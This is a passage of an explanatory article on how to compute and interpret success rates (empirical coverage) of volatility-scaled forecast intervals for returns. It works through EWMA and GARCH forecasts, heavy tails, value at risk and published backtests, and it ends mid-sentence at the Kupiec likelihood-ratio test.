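# Success rates of volatility-scaled forecast intervals for returns: how to measure coverage and read it

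## What is a volatility-scaled forecast interval, and what is its success rate?

A volatility-scaled forecast interval is a range for a future financial return, centred on the expected return and extending a chosen number of predicted standard deviations to either side. The success rate of a series of such intervals is the share of realised returns that fall inside them. Forecasters compare that share with the probability they stated beforehand, and banks run nearly the same check on their estimates of trading losses.

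Suppose on Monday evening a forecaster predicts a volatility of 1.2 percent for a share index on Tuesday, expects a mean return near zero and picks a multiple of 2. The interval, or band, then runs from −2.4 to +2.4 percent. A fall of 1.7 percent on Tuesday would be a success, while a fall or rise of 3.0 percent would be a miss.

### The parts of the forecast

A return is the change in a price over a stated period, expressed as a percentage or a logarithm. *Return to RiskMetrics* (Mina and Xiao, 2001), which restates the risk model J.P. Morgan first published in 1994, uses the logarithmic return $\log(P_T/P_t)$, where $P_t$ is the price at the start of the period and $P_T$ the price at the end. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026) uses the percentage change. Over one day the choice hardly matters, as long as the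 forecast and the outcome use the same type of return. For example, a fall of 3 percent is a logarithmic return of −3.05 percent.

Volatility is the standard deviation of a return over a stated period. The period matters because a market with a volatility of 1.2 percent a day is much more volatile than one with 1.2 percent a month. Predicted volatility is a forecast of the return's standard deviation over a period, made before the period begins.

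Setting the mean to zero does little harm over short periods, because volatility is then much larger than the expected return. Mean forecasts are also unreliable at these horizons. According to Mina and Xiao, those for horizons under three months mostly fail to predict even the sign of the return. Newer forecasting methods have not changed this. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five large pretrained forecasting models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, at horizons from 5 to 120 minutes. None of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat a forecast of no change.

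With $r_t$ for the return on day $t$, $m_t$ for its forecast mean and $\hat\sigma_t$ for predicted volatility, the standardised return is

$$z_t = \frac{r_t - m_t}{\hat\sigma_t}.$$

It expresses the outcome in units of predicted standard deviations. The fall of 3.0 percent in the example has a standardised return of −3.0/1.2 = −2.5. A success means that $m_t - k\hat\sigma_t \le r_t \le m_t + k\hat\sigma_t$, where $k$ is the multiple. Subtracting $m_t$ throughout and dividing by $\hat\sigma_t$ turns this into $|z_t| \le k$. So a success is simply a standardised return no larger than $k$ in absolute value, and the success rate over $n$ days is

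$$\text{success rate}(k) = \frac{\text{number of days with } |z_t| \le k}{n}.$$

Nominal coverage is the forecaster's stated probability that the interval will contain the outcome. The success rate, or empirical coverage, is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. In one part of the futures study, Upadhyay required a model's bands with 80 percent nominal coverage to have a success rate between 75 and 85 percent. The bands of one model, Moirai 2.0, had success rates of 81.5 percent on the Nasdaq contract and 81.4 percent on the S&P contract.

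Nobody observes volatility, even afterwards, because one day yields one daily return and estimating a standard deviation takes many. Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, recalls that critics in the 1990s compared volatility forecasts with squared daily returns, found that the forecasts explained almost none of the variation, and concluded that the forecasts were poor. Much of the fault lay in the comparison, since a single squared return is a very noisy measure of that day's variance. When Bollerslev and Torben Andersen measured each day's variance by summing squared returns within the day, similar forecasts explained as much as half of the variation. Counting successes avoids the problem because it requires only the returns and their forecast intervals. However, the success rate depends on the mean, the predicted volatility and the multiple together, so a wrong rate does not by itself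 show which of them was wrong.

### Why the band has to move

Large price changes, whether up or down, tend to follow large ones, and small changes tend to follow small ones. Because of this clustering, recent returns can help set the width of tomorrow's interval. Bollerslev traces the famous statement of this pattern to Benoit Mandelbrot in 1963. He traces what may be the first systematic evidence for it to a 1972 working paper by Barr Rosenberg, who predicted squared monthly stock returns from earlier ones.

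In a toy market from Mina and Xiao, volatility is 40 percent on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and 10 percent on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and each day's returns follow a normal distribution. The average variance over the week is (3 × 1,600 + 2 × 100)/5 = 1,000, so the overall standard deviation is 31.6 percent. A forecaster who ignores the weekday and uses $k = 2$ draws a fixed band at ±63.2 percent. On the three turbulent days, that is only 1.58 standard deviations, so 11.4 percent of returns miss. On the two calm days, it is more than six standard deviations, and almost none miss. The success rate for the week is 93.2 percent. A forecaster who uses the weekday draws the band at ±80 percent on turbulent days and ±20 percent on calm days, and covers 95.45 percent of returns every day.

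The fixed band's weekly success rate doesn't look alarming, although the band is badly wrong on all five days. Evaluators neglected this problem for a long time. Christoffersen (1998) complained in *Evaluating interval forecasts* that most of the literature tested only the average rate and implicitly assumed a constant error variance, even where the data clearly contradicted that assumption.

### Two ways to predict volatility

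The simpler of the two standard methods is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics model made popular. With a zero mean, the forecast for day $t+1$, made at the close of day $t$, is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2_t + (1-\lambda)\,r_t^2.$$

The new variance is a weighted average of the old forecast and the latest squared return. The decay factor $\lambda$ sets how fast old returns lose their influence and is usually 0.94 for daily data.

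Suppose Tuesday's volatility forecast is 1.2 percent and the index falls by 3.0 percent that day. In squared percentage points, the old variance is 1.2² = 1.44 and the squared return is 9. The updated variance is 0.94 × 1.44 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.3536 + 0.54 = 1.8936, whose square root is 1.38. Wednesday's band at $k = 2$ is about ±2.75 percent, up from ±2.40 percent on Tuesday. If the index had not moved on Tuesday, the new variance would have been 1.3536, predicted volatility 1.16 percent and the band ±2.33 percent. The 3.0 percent fall therefore widens the band by much more than a day without movement would have narrowed it.

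The decay factor of 0.94 is a compromise between series. RiskMetrics chose decay factors by minimising the mean squared difference between the variance forecast and the squared return that followed, and Mina and Xiao report that the best value ranged from 0.9 to 1 across series. At 0.94, the last 112 days carry 99.9 percent of the weight. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, explains that giving more weight to recent returns helps to catch short-term movements in volatility but shrinks the effective sample and adds measurement error. A predicted volatility of 1.2 percent is an estimate, and some of its error affects the success rate.

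In Mina and Xiao's recursion, the variance dated $t$ already includes the return dated $t$. The documentation of arch, a Python package for volatility models, dates the variance by the day it applies to, so it includes returns only up to $t-1$. If code uses Mina and Xiao's formula and divides each return by the volatility of the same date, the forecast includes the outcome it is meant to predict. With $\lambda = 0.94$, no standardised return could then exceed $1/\sqrt{0.06}$, or 4.08, in size, however large the return. A band with a nominal $k = 2$ would actually extend 2.22 predicted standard deviations, so the measured success rate would be too high.

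The other method is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity (heteroskedasticity means a variance that changes). Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, introduced it as an extension of a 1982 model by Robert Engle. Its simplest version, GARCH(1,1), uses one past variance and one past squared return:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\,(r_t - m_t)^2 + \beta\,\hat\sigma^2_t,$$

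with $\omega > 0$ and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at zero or above. The forecaster estimates all three numbers from past returns. If $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, the constant $\omega$ pulls the variance back towards a long-run level of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, whereas the EWMA has no such level. (Setting $\omega = 0$, $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.94$ turns the formula into the EWMA.) For illustration, let $\omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.90$, which implies a long-run volatility of 1 percent. After the same fall of 3.0 percent, the new variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × 1.44 = 2.036, so predicted volatility is 1.43 percent and the band about ±2.85 percent.

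Both recursions are decades old but still useful. Bollerslev writes that GARCH(1,1) has proved surprisingly hard to beat on new data, despite dozens of more elaborate variants. Both methods serve as benchmarks in work by He and Rachev. In Upadhyay's tests of five-minute volatility, a simple EWMA beat Moirai 2.0 on both futures contracts by a small but statistically clear margin.

### From a multiple to a probability

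The multiple $k$ sets how far the band extends, but the forecaster must assume a distribution for the standardised return to work out how often the band should succeed. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality gives only a weak lower bound. For any distribution with a finite variance, at least $1 - 1/k^2$ of outcomes lie within $k$ standard deviations of the mean. This bound is 75 percent at $k = 2$ and zero at $k = 1$.

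The usual assumption is the normal distribution, under which nominal coverage is $2\Phi(k) - 1$, where $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $k$. For the forecast of 1.2 percent this gives:

| Multiple $k$ | Band (percent) | Probability inside (percent) | Probability below the lower edge (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.20 | 68.3 | 15.9 |
| 1.645 | ±1.97 | 90 | 5 |
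| 1.96 | ±2.35 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 2 | ±2.40 | 95.45 | 2.3 |
| 2.326 | ±2.79 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | ±3.60 | 99.7 | 0.13 |

People often round the success rate for $k = 2$ from 95.45 percent to 95 percent, which raises the miss rate by about a tenth, from 4.55 percent to 5 percent.

The model assumes that returns are normal once they are standardised, meaning scaled by volatility. In the weekday market, each day's return is normal, but the pooled returns have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution of the same variance. So heavy tails in raw returns do not refute the model. Whether standardised returns are normal is a separate question that has to be tested on data.

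### An interval for one return, not for the average

A volatility-scaled band is a prediction interval, which is a range for a single new observation. A confidence interval for a mean is a range for the average of the process that generates the observations. Penn State's regression lesson *SLR Estimation & Prediction* explains that the formula for a prediction interval depends strongly on normal errors, while the formula for a confidence interval for the mean does not in large samples.

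The two formulas look alike, so people confuse them. With $n$ past observations of standard deviation $\sigma$, the sample mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The error in predicting one new observation from that mean has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, as derived in a course note from WPI (Worcester Polytechnic Institute), because the new observation's own variance is added to the variance of the sample mean. More data shrinks only the $1/n$ term.

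With a constant daily volatility of 1.2 percent and 250 past days, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean return is about ±0.15 percent, while a 95 percent prediction interval for tomorrow's return is ±2.36 percent. Someone who used the confidence interval to forecast tomorrow's return would succeed on about 10 percent of days instead of the intended 95 percent. With 1,000 past days, the success rate would fall to about 5 percent, so the mistake gets worse as the sample grows.

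*A comparison between behavioral similarity methods vs standard deviation method* (Goldani, 2025) forecasts Apple's daily closing price and gives the margin of a "prediction interval" as $Z \times SD/\sqrt{N}$, which is the formula for the margin of error of a mean. The reported results cannot have come from this formula. The paper's conventional 95 percent interval covered 95.22 percent of prices with a mean width of 14.57 dollars. Dividing that width by 2 × 1.96 gives 3.72 dollars, which lies between the model's typical error on its training data (2.55 dollars) and on its test data (4.31 dollars), as expected if the standard deviation was not divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With $N$ at 250, for example, dividing the test error by $\sqrt{N}$ would have given an interval only about one dollar wide. Most likely the code was right and the printed formula wrong, so a reader who copies the formula will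 get a far worse success rate than the one in the paper.

### The link to value at risk

Banks mostly care about losses, so they state only one edge of the band, called value at risk. This is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. In He and Rachev's notation, the loss is $L_t = -r_t$, and value at risk at confidence level $c$ is the smallest $x$ for which the probability of $L_t \le x$, given what was known the day before, is at least $c$. If returns are normal with zero mean, it equals $\hat\sigma_t$ times the $c$ quantile of the standard normal distribution. Hendricks notes that under normality every percentile is a known multiple of the standard deviation, so one volatility forecast yields all of them.

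For the volatility forecast of 1.2 percent, the 95 percent value at risk is 1.645 × 1.2 = 1.97 percent of the portfolio's value, and the 99 percent figure is 2.79 percent. As the table shows, the lower edge of a two-sided 90 percent band is the 95 percent value at risk, because 5 percent of outcomes lie below that edge and another 5 percent lie above the upper edge. The lower edge of the band with $k = 2$ is the 97.7 percent value at risk. In the risk literature, a loss beyond the value at risk is called a violation or exception, and it corresponds to a miss below the band's lower edge.

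The correspondence between the one-sided and two-sided probabilities relies on symmetry. Suppose that 3.8 percent of returns fall below the lower edge of a $k = 2$ band and 0.75 percent rise above the upper edge. The two-sided success rate is then 95.45 percent, as the normal distribution implies, but returns fall below the lower edge about two thirds more often than that distribution implies. Anyone who holds the portfolio therefore needs separate counts of the returns below and above the band.

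## How is a table of success rates built and read?

A table gives success rates for the same forecasts at several multiples of the forecast volatility, rather than at just one. Comparing its rows helps to show which part of the forecast was wrong.

### Building the table

The table starts from the standardised returns. Ten days might yield −0.3, 0.8, −1.4, 0.1, 2.2, −0.6, 1.1, −2.5, 0.4 and −0.9.

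For each multiple $k$, the forecaster counts the values below $-k$, above $k$ and in between, then divides each count by the number of forecasts. Nominal coverage comes from the assumed distribution, here the normal.

| Multiple $k$ | Nominal coverage (percent) | Success rate (percent) | Misses below (percent) | Misses above (percent) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
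| 2 | 95.45 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The success rate and the two miss rates must add up to 100 in every row. The last column, the number of forecasts, helps reveal whether the code has silently dropped days with missing data. It also indicates roughly how much the rates in a row could vary by chance alone. With ten forecasts, for example, a single day changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

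The rows overlap, so one unusual return can lower the success rate in several of them. The return of −2.5, for example, is a miss at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. Good results in three rows are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence. Subtracting the success rates of neighbouring rows removes the overlap. In this example, 20 percent of returns fell between one and two predicted standard deviations from the centre, compared with 27.2 percent under a normal distribution.

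### Why the two tails need separate columns

A small error in the forecast mean hardly changes the success rate, but it makes misses more common on one side of the band than on the other. Suppose predicted volatility is correct at 1.2 percent, but the forecast mean is 0.12 percentage points too high, a tenth of a standard deviation. At $k = 2$, the lower edge is then 1.9 standard deviations below the true mean and the upper edge is 2.1 above it. If returns are normal, 2.9 percent fall below the band and 1.8 percent rise above it, so misses below are 60 percent more common than misses above. The success rate is 95.3 percent instead of 95.45, because the drop in misses above the band nearly offsets the rise in misses below it.

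An error in the mean pushes misses to the same side in every row, while skewness, meaning a lopsided distribution, can push them to different sides in different rows. If a market has many small gains and a few large losses, most misses of a wide band are below it, but most misses of a very narrow band can be above it. Comparing the two columns at several multiples therefore helps distinguish skewness from an error in the mean.

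*Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (Barigozzi and Hallin, 2019) reports misses below and above the bands separately for 90 large US stocks over 1,948 trading days from 2006 to 2013. One of its methods fits a GARCH(1,1) model to each stock and sets the edges from past standardised returns instead of a fixed normal multiple, aiming for equal miss rates on the two sides. With edges based on the previous 504 days, the 95 percent bands had a success rate of 94.8 percent, with 2.7 percent of returns below and 2.5 percent above. The 99 percent bands had a success rate of 98.8 percent, with 0.66 percent below and 0.56 percent above. Misses below were more common than misses above at all five levels tested, which would fit a forecast mean that was slightly too high in a period that included the 2008 crash. The imbalance is small, and the success rates alone don't show it.

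### A wrong scale moves every row the same way

Let $c$ be predicted volatility divided by true volatility, so that $c = 0.9$ means a forecast 10 percent too low. A band of $k$ predicted standard deviations is then only $ck$ true standard deviations wide on each side. If returns are normal once divided by their true volatility, and the forecast mean is right, the band covers

$$2\Phi(ck) - 1.$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $k = 1$, this is $2\Phi(0.9) - 1$, or 63.2 percent instead of 68.3. At $k = 1.96$ it is $2\Phi(1.764) - 1$, or 92.2 percent instead of 95. Because $\Phi$ is increasing, a forecast that is too low lowers the success rate in every row, and one that is too high raises it.

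In percentage points, the shortfall is largest near $k = 1$, at about five points, and is only 0.4 points at $k = 3$. But the miss rate grows proportionally more at $k = 3$, where it rises by a factor of about 2.6 (from 0.27 to 0.69 percent), than at $k = 1$, where it rises by about a sixth (from 31.7 to 36.8 percent). Someone who looks only at differences in success rates will therefore think the outer rows are fine, although they are the worst rows for anyone worried about rare losses.

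### A wrong shape makes the rows cross

Standardised returns may have heavy tails even if predicted volatility is exactly right. The usual model for such returns is Student's t distribution. Its tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller, and it approaches the normal distribution as that parameter grows.

Five degrees of freedom is a realistic choice for daily returns. In *A gentle introduction to the RM 2006 methodology*, Zumbach (2006) divided daily returns on the FTSE 100 share index by volatility forecasts. A t distribution with that many degrees of freedom fit the results well, while a normal distribution had too little probability in the tails.

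An ordinary t variable $T$ with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has variance $\nu/(\nu-2)$, which is 5/3 for $\nu = 5$. To compare it fairly with the standard normal, one has to shrink it to unit variance by multiplying by $\sqrt{3/5}$. The probability of falling within $k$ standard deviations is therefore the probability that $|T| \le k\sqrt{5/3}$. For 5 degrees of freedom it has a closed form:

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\theta + \sin\theta\cos\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}\sin\theta\cos^3\theta\right), \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{k}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

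The formula gives coverage of 74.7 percent at $k = 1$, where the angle $\theta$ is 30 degrees, 95.1 percent at $k = 2$, and 98.8 percent at $k = 3$, where $\theta$ is 60 degrees. For a normal distribution, the figures are 68.3, 95.45 and 99.7 percent. Intervals for heavy-tailed returns therefore cover more than the normal figure at $k = 1$ and less at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. This happens because the variance is held fixed. A few very large values account for much of it, so more of the remaining values have to be small.

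The two curves cross just below $k = 1.9$, close to the most commonly used multiple. For any unit-variance t distribution with four or more degrees of freedom, the multiple that covers 95 percent lies between 1.96 and 2.00. The multiple that covers 99 percent ranges from 2.58 for the normal to 3.26 for four degrees of freedom. The 95 percent row therefore depends very little on how heavy the tails are, and a good result there is little evidence of good results in the 68 and 99 percent rows.

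A real forecast can easily have both faults. The next table gives the average success rates, in percent, that a forecaster who assumes normality should expect under each fault and under both. In the last column, the band is $0.9k$ true standard deviations wide, so $0.9k$ replaces $k$ in the t formula.

| Multiple $k$ | Normal, as promised | Volatility 10 percent too low | Heavy tails ($\nu = 5$) | Both |
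|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| 1.645 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| 1.96 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 95.45 | 92.8 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| 2.576 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

The first row of the last column is misleading. The success rate at $k = 1$ is two percentage points above the promised rate, so a forecaster who checked only that row would conclude that predicted volatility was a little too high, when it is 10 percent too low. At $k = 2.576$, the miss rate is three times the promised 1 percent.

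An analyst can separate the two faults by dividing the volatility multiple that would have given each band its nominal coverage by the multiple the forecaster used. If the only fault is a volatility forecast that is 10 percent too low, this ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11, in every row. If the scale is right but the tails are heavy, the ratio rises down the table. For a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, it is 0.86 at 68.3 percent, 0.95 at 90 percent, 1.02 at 95 percent and 1.21 at 99 percent. If both faults are present, each of these figures is 1.11 times as large.

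In Barigozzi and Hallin's study, the edges of the GARCH bands came from past standardised returns, so their shape could follow the data. The 99 percent bands were on average 3.5 times as wide as the 68 percent bands, whereas normal multiples would have made them 2.6 times as wide.

### Twelve methods on a thousand currency portfolios

Hendricks ran a test of this kind on value at risk. He drew 1,000 random portfolios of eight currencies against the dollar and computed one-day value at risk for each, at the 95 and 99 percent confidence levels, on 3,005 trading days between 1983 and the start of 1995. He used only earlier data for each figure.

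He compared twelve methods. Five estimated volatility from an equally weighted window of 50 to 1,250 days, and three used an EWMA. All eight applied multiples from the normal distribution. The other four used historical simulation, which takes the threshold from the largest losses in a past window without estimating volatility. All twelve methods are one-sided, so a rate of 95 percent corresponds to the lower edge of a band with $k = 1.645$.

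Hendricks also calculated the factor by which each measure would have had to grow or shrink to reach its target exactly, which is the ratio described above. Averages across the portfolios for eight of the methods were:

| Method | Covered at 95 percent | Covered at 99 percent | Factor needed at 95 percent | Factor needed at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 50 days | 94.8 | 98.3 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
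| Equal weights, 250 days | 95.3 | 98.4 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| Equal weights, 1,250 days | 95.4 | 98.5 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.94$ | 94.7 | 98.2 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.97$ | 95.0 | 98.4 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 95.4 | 98.5 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Historical simulation, 125 days | 94.4 | 98.3 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Historical simulation, 1,250 days | 95.1 | 99.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

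At 95 percent, every method was close to its target. At 99 percent, only the longest historical simulation reached it, and the other eleven covered between 98.2 and 98.8 percent. Most of those eleven needed scaling up by a factor of 1.10 to 1.15 to reach the target. The equally weighted method with 1,250 days went from covering slightly too much at 95 percent to covering too little at 99.

Hendricks considers the shortfalls small in probability. A rate of 98.2 percent instead of 99 means about two extra exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. But he points out that correcting the shortfalls would require a large increase in a bank's risk figure, of a tenth or more. Under a normal distribution, going from 98.4 to 99 percent would require an increase of only about 8 percent.

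Hendricks infers from the factors at 99 percent that a t distribution with four to six degrees of freedom would suit that level but would substantially overstate risk at 95 percent. That is true if someone applies the 99 percent correction to the 95 percent figure. But his formula rescales the t distribution to unit variance, which puts its 95th percentile 4 to 8 percent below the normal one, so using it properly would have made the 95 percent measures too small.

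Taken together, the two levels suggest that the tails may be somewhat lighter than the 99 percent row alone implies. The EWMA with $\lambda = 0.94$ needed factors of 1.02 and 1.14. A t distribution with seven degrees of freedom needs 0.97 and 1.09 if predicted volatility is right, and 1.02 and 1.14 if it is about 5 percent too low. So part of the shortfall at 99 percent may come from volatility forecasts that are too low. The EWMA factors are averages over many portfolios, so I would not put much weight on the exact number of degrees of freedom.

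Two other results show what the coverage figures leave out. The 1 percent of losses that were largest relative to the 99 percent value at risk averaged between 1.30 and 1.48 times that measure, depending on the method. If returns were normal and the measure correct, the average would be about 1.15. A count of misses does not reflect the size of these losses. The second result is that the method with the best coverage, historical simulation over 1,250 days, could barely tell risky days from calm ones. The correlation between its risk measure and the size of the portfolio's gain or loss was about zero, compared with 0.23 for the EWMA with $\lambda = 0.94$.

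### Forty stocks in Johannesburg

Kyakutwika and Bartlett (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE using Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Linear Models*, report success rates for two-sided bands at seven levels. They forecast the daily returns of 40 stocks on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange with a model that links each stock to one other stock, its "parent". The test period covered 873 trading days from January 2019 to June 2022, giving 34,920 forecasts. Kyakutwika and Bartlett built the bands with multiples from the normal distribution, although the single-stock models inside their method forecast with a t distribution.

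| Nominal coverage (percent) | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (percent) | 14.4 | 26.5 | 60.4 | 86.0 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.4 |

The bands cover too much at every level up to 95 percent and too little at 99. The excess is ten points at the 50 percent level and less than one at 95. Heavy tails produce this change from too much coverage to too little, and it occurs at a higher level here because the bands are also somewhat too wide. A unit-variance t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a predicted volatility 7 percent too high would give 60.6, 86.3, 92.8, 95.8 and 98.4 percent for the five highest levels, all within 0.3 points of the actual rates. The match is looser at the two lowest levels, and it does not prove that standardised returns follow this distribution, because errors in predicted volatility that vary from day to day can also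 make them look heavy-tailed.

The stock of the internet company Naspers shows why one row is not enough. Its 95 percent bands had a success rate of 95.0 percent, but its 50 percent bands covered 61.1 percent of returns. Its 99 percent bands covered 97.9 percent, so they missed 2.1 percent of returns instead of the intended 1 percent.

Kyakutwika and Bartlett also gave each stock two parents, and then five. The success rate went up at all seven levels both times. With five parents, it was 62.0 percent at the 50 percent level, 96.2 at 95 percent and 98.6 at 99 percent. When all the rows rise together, the bands have probably widened, so the change seems to have affected the scale much more than the shape. The rate at 99 percent moved closer to its target, although the table as a whole got worse.

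They treat coverage that is too high as better than coverage that is too low by the same amount. This makes sense for a bank's loss limit, but a "50 percent" band that contains 60 percent of returns is too wide for someone who wants to know how much a stock typically moves.

### Bands taken from option prices

Many traders predict volatility from option prices instead of past returns. They use implied volatility, which is the volatility that makes an option-pricing formula reproduce an option's market price. It is usually an annual figure, so calculating a daily band means dividing it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252. An implied volatility of 19 percent a year becomes 1.20 percent a day. Dividing by the square root of 365 instead would give 0.99 percent and a band 17 percent narrower, so readers need to know which day count a table uses before they can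 interpret it.

We should expect such bands to cover too much, because option prices reflect what investors will pay for protection as well as how much they expect prices to move. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, note that options with different strike prices (the prices at which their holders may buy or sell) reveal the market's "risk-neutral" distribution of returns, which is the distribution that would explain the option prices if investors did not care about risk. Because investors pay extra for insurance against turbulent markets, this distribution tends to be wider than the distribution of the returns that follow.

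Economists call the resulting gap between implied and realised variance the variance risk premium. Peter Carr and Liuren Wu measured it in 2009 for five stock indices and 35 individual stocks. On average, implied variance was well above realised variance for the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index, but the gap varied widely across individual stocks. The case for overcoverage is therefore much stronger for bands on a broad index than on a single company.

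Suppose implied volatility is 20 percent above true volatility. With normal returns, the success rate would be 77.0 percent at $k = 1$ and 98.4 percent at $k = 2$. With the heavy-tailed returns used above, it would be 81.8 percent at $k = 1$, 97.3 percent at $k = 2$ and 99.4 percent at $k = 3$. The last figure is still below the nominal 99.7 percent, and the miss rate is twice what it should be. So a band can be far too wide for ordinary returns and still miss too many extreme ones. A high success rate at $k = 1$ also doesn't show that the options market forecasts well, since overstating volatility raises that rate.

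### Checking every level at once

A table has only as many rows as its author chose. Diebold and colleagues proposed a way to check all levels together, based on the probability integral transform. For each return, the forecaster calculates the probability that the forecast had given to a return that low or lower:

$$u_t = F_t(r_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. For a normal forecast this is $\Phi(z_t)$. A standardised return of −2.5, for example, has $u_t = 0.006$. A return exactly at the forecast mean has $u_t = 0.5$.

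If the forecasts are right, the values of $u_t$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, $u_t$ is at most 0.3 when the return is at or below the forecast's 30th percentile, which happens with probability 30 percent if the forecast is correct. The same reasoning applies to every other number between 0 and 1. For one-day forecasts, the values should also be independent of one another.

Every row of the table can be computed from these values. The success rate at multiple $k$ is the share of $u_t$ between $\Phi(-k)$ and $\Phi(k)$, so at $k = 1$ it is the share between 0.159 and 0.841. The shape of a histogram of $u_t$ shows what is wrong with the forecasts. If predicted volatility is too low, values pile up at both ends, and if it is too high, they pile up in the middle. A wrong mean tilts the histogram. Heavy tails produce a bump in the middle and a wing at each end, a shape Diebold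 and colleagues call a "butterfly".

A histogram can hide fat tails if its outer bins are too wide. For a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and, again, correct volatility, the two outermost of ten bins together hold 15.9 percent of the values instead of 20, so the ends look too empty. With forty bins they hold 5.3 percent instead of 5, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The excess is plain only in the outermost half percent on each side, which together hold 2.1 percent of the values instead of 1. A histogram therefore does not replace the 99 percent row unless its outer bins are very narrow.

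Zumbach avoids bins by using the cumulative share. For each probability $p$, let $\delta(p)$ be the share of values $u_t$ at or below $p$, minus $p$ itself. A perfect forecast has $\delta(p) = 0$ everywhere. The error in a two-sided success rate is then $\delta(\Phi(k)) - \delta(\Phi(-k))$, which also explains why a wrong mean is so hard to see in that rate: it shifts both terms in the same direction, and they cancel. To compare methods, Zumbach reduces the curve to one number,

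$$d_m = (m+1)\,2^m \int_0^1 |\delta(p)|\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^m dp,$$

where $m$ is an even number. The factor in front ensures that a constant gap of 0.01 gives a score of 0.01. A large $m$ puts most of the weight on the extremes, which is what a risk manager wants, but someone interested in ordinary days would choose a small one.

Diebold and colleagues prefer graphs to a single test statistic, because a rejection alone doesn't show why the forecasts failed. They tried their method on 8,000 simulated returns with changing volatility and heavy tails, fitting models on the first half and checking them on the second. A normal forecast with constant volatility produced the butterfly. A GARCH model with normal errors reduced it but left a hump in the middle and slight peaks at the ends, and a GARCH model with t-distributed errors removed the butterfly. On S&P 500 returns from 1979 to 1995,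 with models fitted to earlier data, the normal GARCH model again left a slight butterfly, and the t version improved the histogram a little.

The simulation also included a forecast that used the overall distribution of the first 4,000 returns, unchanged, for every later day. The histogram of $u_t$ for this forecast was almost perfectly flat, so a table of success rates would have looked excellent at every multiple. But the squared deviations of $u_t$ from their average were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because the forecast ignored changes in volatility.

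## How far can a success rate stray from the nominal rate by chance?

Even a perfect forecast rarely has a success rate exactly equal to its nominal coverage, because the rate comes from a limited number of returns. To see how large the gap can be, let $p$ be the promised miss rate and score each forecast 1 for a miss and 0 for a success. If the forecast is right, each score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. If the misses are also independent, the variances add up, so the number of misses in $n$ forecasts has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number by $n$ gives the miss rate, whose standard error is

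$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The success rate is one minus the miss rate, so it has the same standard error. For 250 forecasts at 95 percent, this is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/250}$, or 1.4 percentage points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of 95 percent is about 92.3 to 97.7 percent, or 6 to 19 misses. If the intervals are correctly calibrated, the success rate falls in that range 96 percent of the time, so a rate of 93 percent over one trading year is unremarkable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts. If misses cluster in time or the forecasts cover overlapping periods, the true standard error is usually larger than the formula gives.

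The next table compares the standard error over 250 days with the shortfall of a normal forecast whose predicted volatility is 10 percent too low.

| Nominal coverage (percent) | Misses a correct forecast averages | Standard error (points) | Shortfall if volatility is 10 percent too low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.3 | 79.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 95 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

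The shortfall is about two standard errors at 95 percent and less in the other rows, so a year of data is barely enough to notice a volatility error of this size.

At $k = 3$, a correct normal forecast averages less than one miss a year and has none in 51 percent of years. With heavy-tailed returns ($\nu = 5$) and correct volatility, the average would be 2.9 misses a year, but about 5 percent of years would still have none. A success rate of 100 percent in this row is therefore weak evidence of normal tails.

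### The likelihood-ratio test

The usual test of a success rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares the probability of the observed misses under two miss rates: the promised rate $p$ and the observed rate $x/n$, where $x$ is the number of misses. The statistic is

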